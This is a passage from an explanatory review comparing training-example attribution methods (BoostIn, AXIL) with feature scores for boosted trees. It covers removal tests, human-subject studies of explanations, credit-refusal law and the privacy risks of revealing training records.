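The one-split tree suggests why it works anyway. P4, P5 and P6 have equal weights for T, so the weights can't predict the very different effects of deleting each point alone. But the weights are a good guide to which group to delete. Without those three points, the tree has no examples with A = 1, so it splits the rest on B and its prediction for T falls from 7.33 to 1. Large weights mark the examples that the model relies on near T, and deleting all of them forces it to use the remaining examples instead.

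AXIL's lead might shrink with LightGBM's default minimum of 20 training examples per leaf. Geertsema and Lu allowed leaves with as few as two, and deleting a few rows can empty a leaf that small but removes only part of a larger one. They tested one configuration and one training-test split of each dataset.

### Rise in loss or absolute change

Ranking by absolute score works better for weights than for signed effects. In the two-tree booster, BoostIn's top two scores for T by absolute size are 0.511 for P4 and −0.407 for P6, yet deleting both examples moves the prediction by only 0.01. Their opposite signs mean that they pull T's prediction in opposite directions, so the effects of deleting both tend to cancel out. Brophy and colleagues used a signed ranking, which avoids such pairs.

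AXIL also has this problem. It ranks P4 first, with P5 and P6 tied for second. Deleting P4 and P5 raises the prediction by 3.53, while deleting P4 and P6 hardly changes it, so the result of deleting the top two points depends on how the software breaks the tie. But AXIL weights are mostly positive and don't depend on whether a label is high or low, so ranking them by absolute size discards little information. Ranking BoostIn scores this way discards the direction of the effect, which is much of the information in the score.

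A test based on loss has the opposite bias, because it favors methods that directly target increases in loss. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, instead score a subset of the training data by how much more uncertain the model becomes about a case when that subset is removed. An example can reduce that uncertainty without having an unusual label, so a test based on loss may underrate its importance.

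The two measures also suit different purposes. A developer tracing an error needs the loss, and can calculate it from the true target. A loan applicant asking which past cases shaped a decision has no true outcome to compare with the prediction, and so can use only the change in the prediction. BoostIn has the stronger record for the developer's purpose and AXIL for the applicant's, provided that the model is a squared-error booster. A fairer comparison would test both methods on both measures, and would use each example's label to convert its AXIL weight into an estimated effect of deleting it.

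### The label-perturbation test

In their label test, Geertsema and Lu held the trees' structure fixed and raised the labels of 30 training examples per dataset by one standard deviation each. With the structure fixed, the true change in a prediction is the AXIL weight times the change in the label, so the test compares AXIL with itself, as they acknowledge. AXIL's perfect score is therefore not evidence that it is more accurate.

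The test is also weak evidence about retraining. On the CPU dataset, BoostIn's correlation in this test was only 0.02, yet in the removal test the examples it chose moved predictions by an amount within 5% of AXIL's. The label tests that Brophy and colleagues ran are more informative about retraining, because they retrained the model after changing the labels, which let the splits change too.

### Who ran the comparisons

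In each study, the best method was one the researchers had proposed themselves. Brophy and colleagues developed BoostIn and TREX, and Geertsema and Lu developed AXIL. That doesn't make the results wrong, and both groups published their code, but each group used a measure that suited the method that did best.

*Enhancing Influence Estimation in Gradient Boosted Decision Trees Through Hierarchical Analysis*, a more recent master's thesis by Choubey (2025), also tests a method that it proposes. BoostIn requires a training example to share a leaf with the test case. The new method, BoostInLCA, relaxes this rule by also using the nodes above the leaves that both cases pass through. On 13 datasets, using the ABCBoost boosting library, it beat BoostIn in three of five experiments and did about equally well in the other two. There still seems to be no comparison on trees by researchers whose own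 methods weren't among those tested.

The AXIL study also has no classification problems, which AXIL cannot handle exactly under log-loss. It leaves out LOO retraining, LeafRefit and SubSample, so it can't show whether AXIL would choose better groups than a method that lets the tree structure change. Both large studies cover only boosted trees, so they give no guidance on random forests, where an analyst can also use the trees trained without a given example. Both also score rankings by the effect of deleting groups of rows, so they don't show how closely any of the fast scores matches the actual effect of deleting one row.

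## What people can do with each kind of explanation

Retraining tests show whether a score identifies the training rows that matter to a model, but not whether seeing those rows helps anyone. Testing that requires experiments with people, which measure three outcomes: whether people can predict what the model will do, whether they like the explanation, and whether they show appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

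Most of these experiments used nearest neighbours as examples, rather than the rows with the largest influence or weight. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about methods such as BoostIn and AXIL.

### Predicting what the model will do

In 2021, Wang and Yin compared four kinds of explanation, including feature contributions and nearest neighbours, on the task of predicting whether defendants would reoffend. When people knew something about the subject, feature contributions helped them more than the other kinds did to understand the model, notice its uncertainty and trust it appropriately. Cau and Spano (2025) summarise this line of work in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*.

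van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested prediction directly. They gave 45 people advice on insulin doses from a fictional system, with if-then rules, examples or no explanation. The rules helped people identify the factor behind a piece of advice, but neither the rules nor the examples helped them predict the advice in new situations. Feature scores were not part of the test, and they are less explicit than rules, because they don't state where the model's decision would change.

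An explanation of one prediction can reveal little about the next case. The two-level tree predicts 4 for T, and B's interventional score is −2.25. Changing B from 0 to 1 raises the prediction to 9, though a user might expect 6.25 from the score. Showing the user P4, the only training example in T's leaf, wouldn't reveal this either.

Examples may work better with pictures. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to predict which bird species a model would name in four new images. Explanations with examples appeared to make the model easier to predict, but they also led people to accept more of its mistakes.

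### Relying on the model only when it is right

The best result for example-based explanations on tabular data comes from a small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. Half of its 26 participants judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, and half guessed professions from online biographies. Each participant made 16 decisions alone and then repeated them with a random forest's predictions. Eight of the predictions came with LIME scores and eight with the two nearest training examples.

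| Task | Alone | With LIME | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (table) | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession (text) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The forest was right on 62.5% of these cases, so people with examples did better than people working alone or the forest alone. The gain on the income task was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

Each example came with its true label as well as the forest's prediction, so participants could see whether the forest had been wrong about similar people. On the income task, they accepted 32 of 39 wrong predictions with LIME and 24 of 39 with examples. If the forest had been wrong about both examples, they overruled its wrong prediction in 11 of 13 cases. If it had been right about at least one, they did so in only 4 of 26. (A forest grown until every leaf contains a single class gets nearly all its training examples right, so an analyst would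 need out-of-bag predictions to show such errors.)

Cau and Spano found no comparable benefit in a larger study. Their 288 participants approved or rejected loan applications with 11 features, and most of them had help from a random forest. One group also saw SHAP scores and another saw the three nearest training examples. The improvement with SHAP was not significant at the study's threshold (p = 0.035 against 0.01), and the examples had no measurable effect on accuracy, reliance or mental effort. The forest's reported confidence had a much clearer effect on reliance. Participants agreed with the forest's two confident but wrong predictions 73% and 85% of the time.

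These studies differed in what they showed beside each example.

| Study | Data | What came with each example | Effect of the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Table and text | Prediction and true label | About 10 points more accurate than alone |
| Cau and Spano | Table | Prediction only | None measurable |
| Casolin and colleagues | Images | Neither | More wrong advice accepted |
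| van der Waa and colleagues | Fictional insulin advice | Advice that had proved correct | More advice followed, no significant gain in accuracy |

The last row comes from a second experiment with another 45 people, in which the system was right two-thirds of the time. In the bird study, people who started with the right answer and then received wrong advice kept their answer 89% of the time when the advice came without an explanation, 84% with SHAP, 79% with examples and 73% with both.

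These results suggest that examples showing where the model has failed before help people catch errors. Other examples may just make the advice more persuasive. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies varied the labels alone. The participants also differed, since most of those in the study by Chen and colleagues had experience with machine learning. Thinking aloud may also have made them examine the examples more carefully.

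People can find good reasons to doubt a prediction by checking the labels of the training examples behind it. The one-split tree predicts 7.33 for T from the targets of P4, P5 and P6, but P4 has exactly the same features as T and a target of only 4. People couldn't learn this from the feature scores, which are 2.83 for A and 0 for B.

Other evidence for examples comes from studies using images. Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, 2022) tested 501 people on a mushroom-picking task and found that nearest neighbours improved decisions more than heatmaps or concepts did. Leichtmann, Humer and Hinterreiter (*Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*) found that people did better with both attributions and examples than with neither, but this comparison can't show how much each contributed.

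People's decisions can improve when they see an explanation, even if its content does not help them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on detecting deceptive texts. Nearest-neighbour examples and LIME heatmaps improved people's decisions, but so did heatmaps that highlighted words at random.

### When a row is too hard to read

The results for images may not carry over to tables. People can see at a glance that two mushrooms look different, but they have to compare two rows column by column. Three neighbours with 11 features each, as in the loan study, have 33 values to check. Cau and Spano expected that some people would follow the majority of the neighbours instead. With the 127 features of the hospital data, three neighbours would have 381 values.

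Researchers often avoid this problem by using tables with few columns. *CoAX* (2026), which studies how people interpret feature scores from models including XGBoost, limits each dataset to five features. *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), which turns TreeSHAP scores into sentences, also uses five. Neither study can show how people would cope with a bank's table of several hundred columns.

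To learn from a row, a reader needs to know how it differs from the case and how much each difference changes the outcome. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this with 330 people who estimated house prices or salaries from one to four examples. One group saw only the examples, and another also saw the weights of a linear regression. A third saw each example's value adjusted for its differences from the case, using a linear approximation. These three groups did about equally well.

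The fourth group could follow the adjustments step by step, and its errors were significantly smaller. In one example, a comparable house had sold for $600,000. The model estimated that reducing its living area to match the house in question would lower the price by $76,800, improving its condition would add $2,800, and moving it slightly closer to the city centre would add $44,800. The adjusted price was about $570,700.

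This explanation combines both kinds by using a training example as the baseline for a feature attribution. It is much like the contrastive comparisons that Merrick and Taly recommend. It worked best with a few examples. People made fewer errors with two examples than with one, but more with four than with three.

Adjustments can't help if the columns mean nothing to the reader, as with anonymised codes. Examples may not help either. Dong and colleagues recommend them for such features but tested their method only on images, which people can look at without considering individual pixels. A table row contains only its features, so if those are meaningless, an analyst has to go back to the original record, such as the loan file, to learn anything from the example.

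### Liking an explanation

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to how much it helps them. In the first insulin experiment, the correlation between how well people thought they understood the system and how well they predicted its advice was −0.007. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), 63% of participants preferred an AI that explained its advice with general rules to one that used examples, but this preference doesn't show which AI led to better decisions.

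The studies on tabular data found similar mismatches between how people rated explanations and how well they performed with them. Cau and Spano's participants rated SHAP scores easier to understand than counterfactual examples. Neither significantly improved accuracy, though counterfactuals came slightly closer. Zhang and colleagues found that people's errors differed clearly between explanations, but their ratings of helpfulness and ease of use hardly differed. A company that chooses explanations by customer satisfaction could therefore pick one that makes its advice more persuasive without improving anyone's decisions.

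### Finding faulty training data

For developers, the main advantage of training examples is that they point to problems in the data that can be corrected. Influence scores can locate flipped labels and, as in the hospital readmission experiments, groups that the training data represent badly. Feature scores can't locate these problems because they describe only the finished model.

No method can display a missing row, but an example-based explanation can show which existing rows the model used in its place. If the largest weights behind a prediction for a young patient all belong to older patients, the developer has a reason to look for more data on young people. Feature scores are more useful when an entire column is faulty. For example, a high score for an application's reference number would suggest that the number contains information about the outcome that won't be available for new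 cases.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

Feature scores suit laws that require reasons for a decision. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles applicants who are refused credit to a statement of the specific principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful, according to the commentary.

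In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a circular stating that these requirements also apply to lenders that use complex algorithms. The circular only interprets the requirements, which come from the statute and the regulation.

The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal based on a credit score. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. If the total score is a sum with one term per factor, both methods calculate each factor's interventional Shapley value, which is the applicant's term minus the average term over the background rows. The methods differ only in which applicants they use as background data. If most applicants have short credit histories, a short history may be a principal reason under the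 first method but not under the second.

A tree ensemble's score usually isn't a sum of separate feature effects, so a lender still has to justify how it divides the effects of interacting features. But even if a feature score is disputed, the applicant can see which factor it refers to. With a list of past borrowers who defaulted, the applicant would have to guess what those borrowers had in common.

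European law also requires an explanation of how an applicant's own data affected the result. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula is not enough, but suggested that saying how different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that believes an explanation would reveal other people's protected data must submit the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing rights. A bank that explained decisions with real training records would face this problem every time.

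### Disclosing training records

Showing someone a training example reveals a record, and removing the name may not hide whose it is. A membership inference attack tries to establish whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. For instance, if a model was trained only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

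Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested such attacks in *Privacy Risks of Explaining Machine Learning Models* (2019). Gradient-based feature scores leaked considerably more about whether a record was in the training data than predicted labels alone, and explanations that returned influential training records leaked even more. This is partly because a training record often strongly influences the model's prediction for that same record, so an attacker can submit a suspected record and check whether the explanation returns it.

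They also showed that an attacker could recover a substantial part of the training set by collecting the records returned for many different inputs, and that outliers and members of minorities were at greater risk than other people. With the one-split tree, two requests would be enough to recover all six records. An explanation for T that lists every example with a positive weight would reveal P4, P5 and P6, and one for any case with A = 0 would reveal the other three.

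Later work found related risks in counterfactual explanations. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) showed that the distance between a person's data and the suggested counterfactual can help an attacker infer whether that person was in the training data. *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations* (Goethals, Sörensen and Martens, 2022) considered counterfactuals that are real people's records. An attacker who already knows someone's age, occupation and postcode could recognise that person in the explanation and learn the remaining details. The paper proposed generalising the explanation until it matches at least $k$ people, for example by giving an age range instead of an exact age.

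Generalising a record also makes it a less precise explanation. The most influential examples are often unusual, so they may need the most generalising. Developers who already have access to the training table can inspect the full rows instead.
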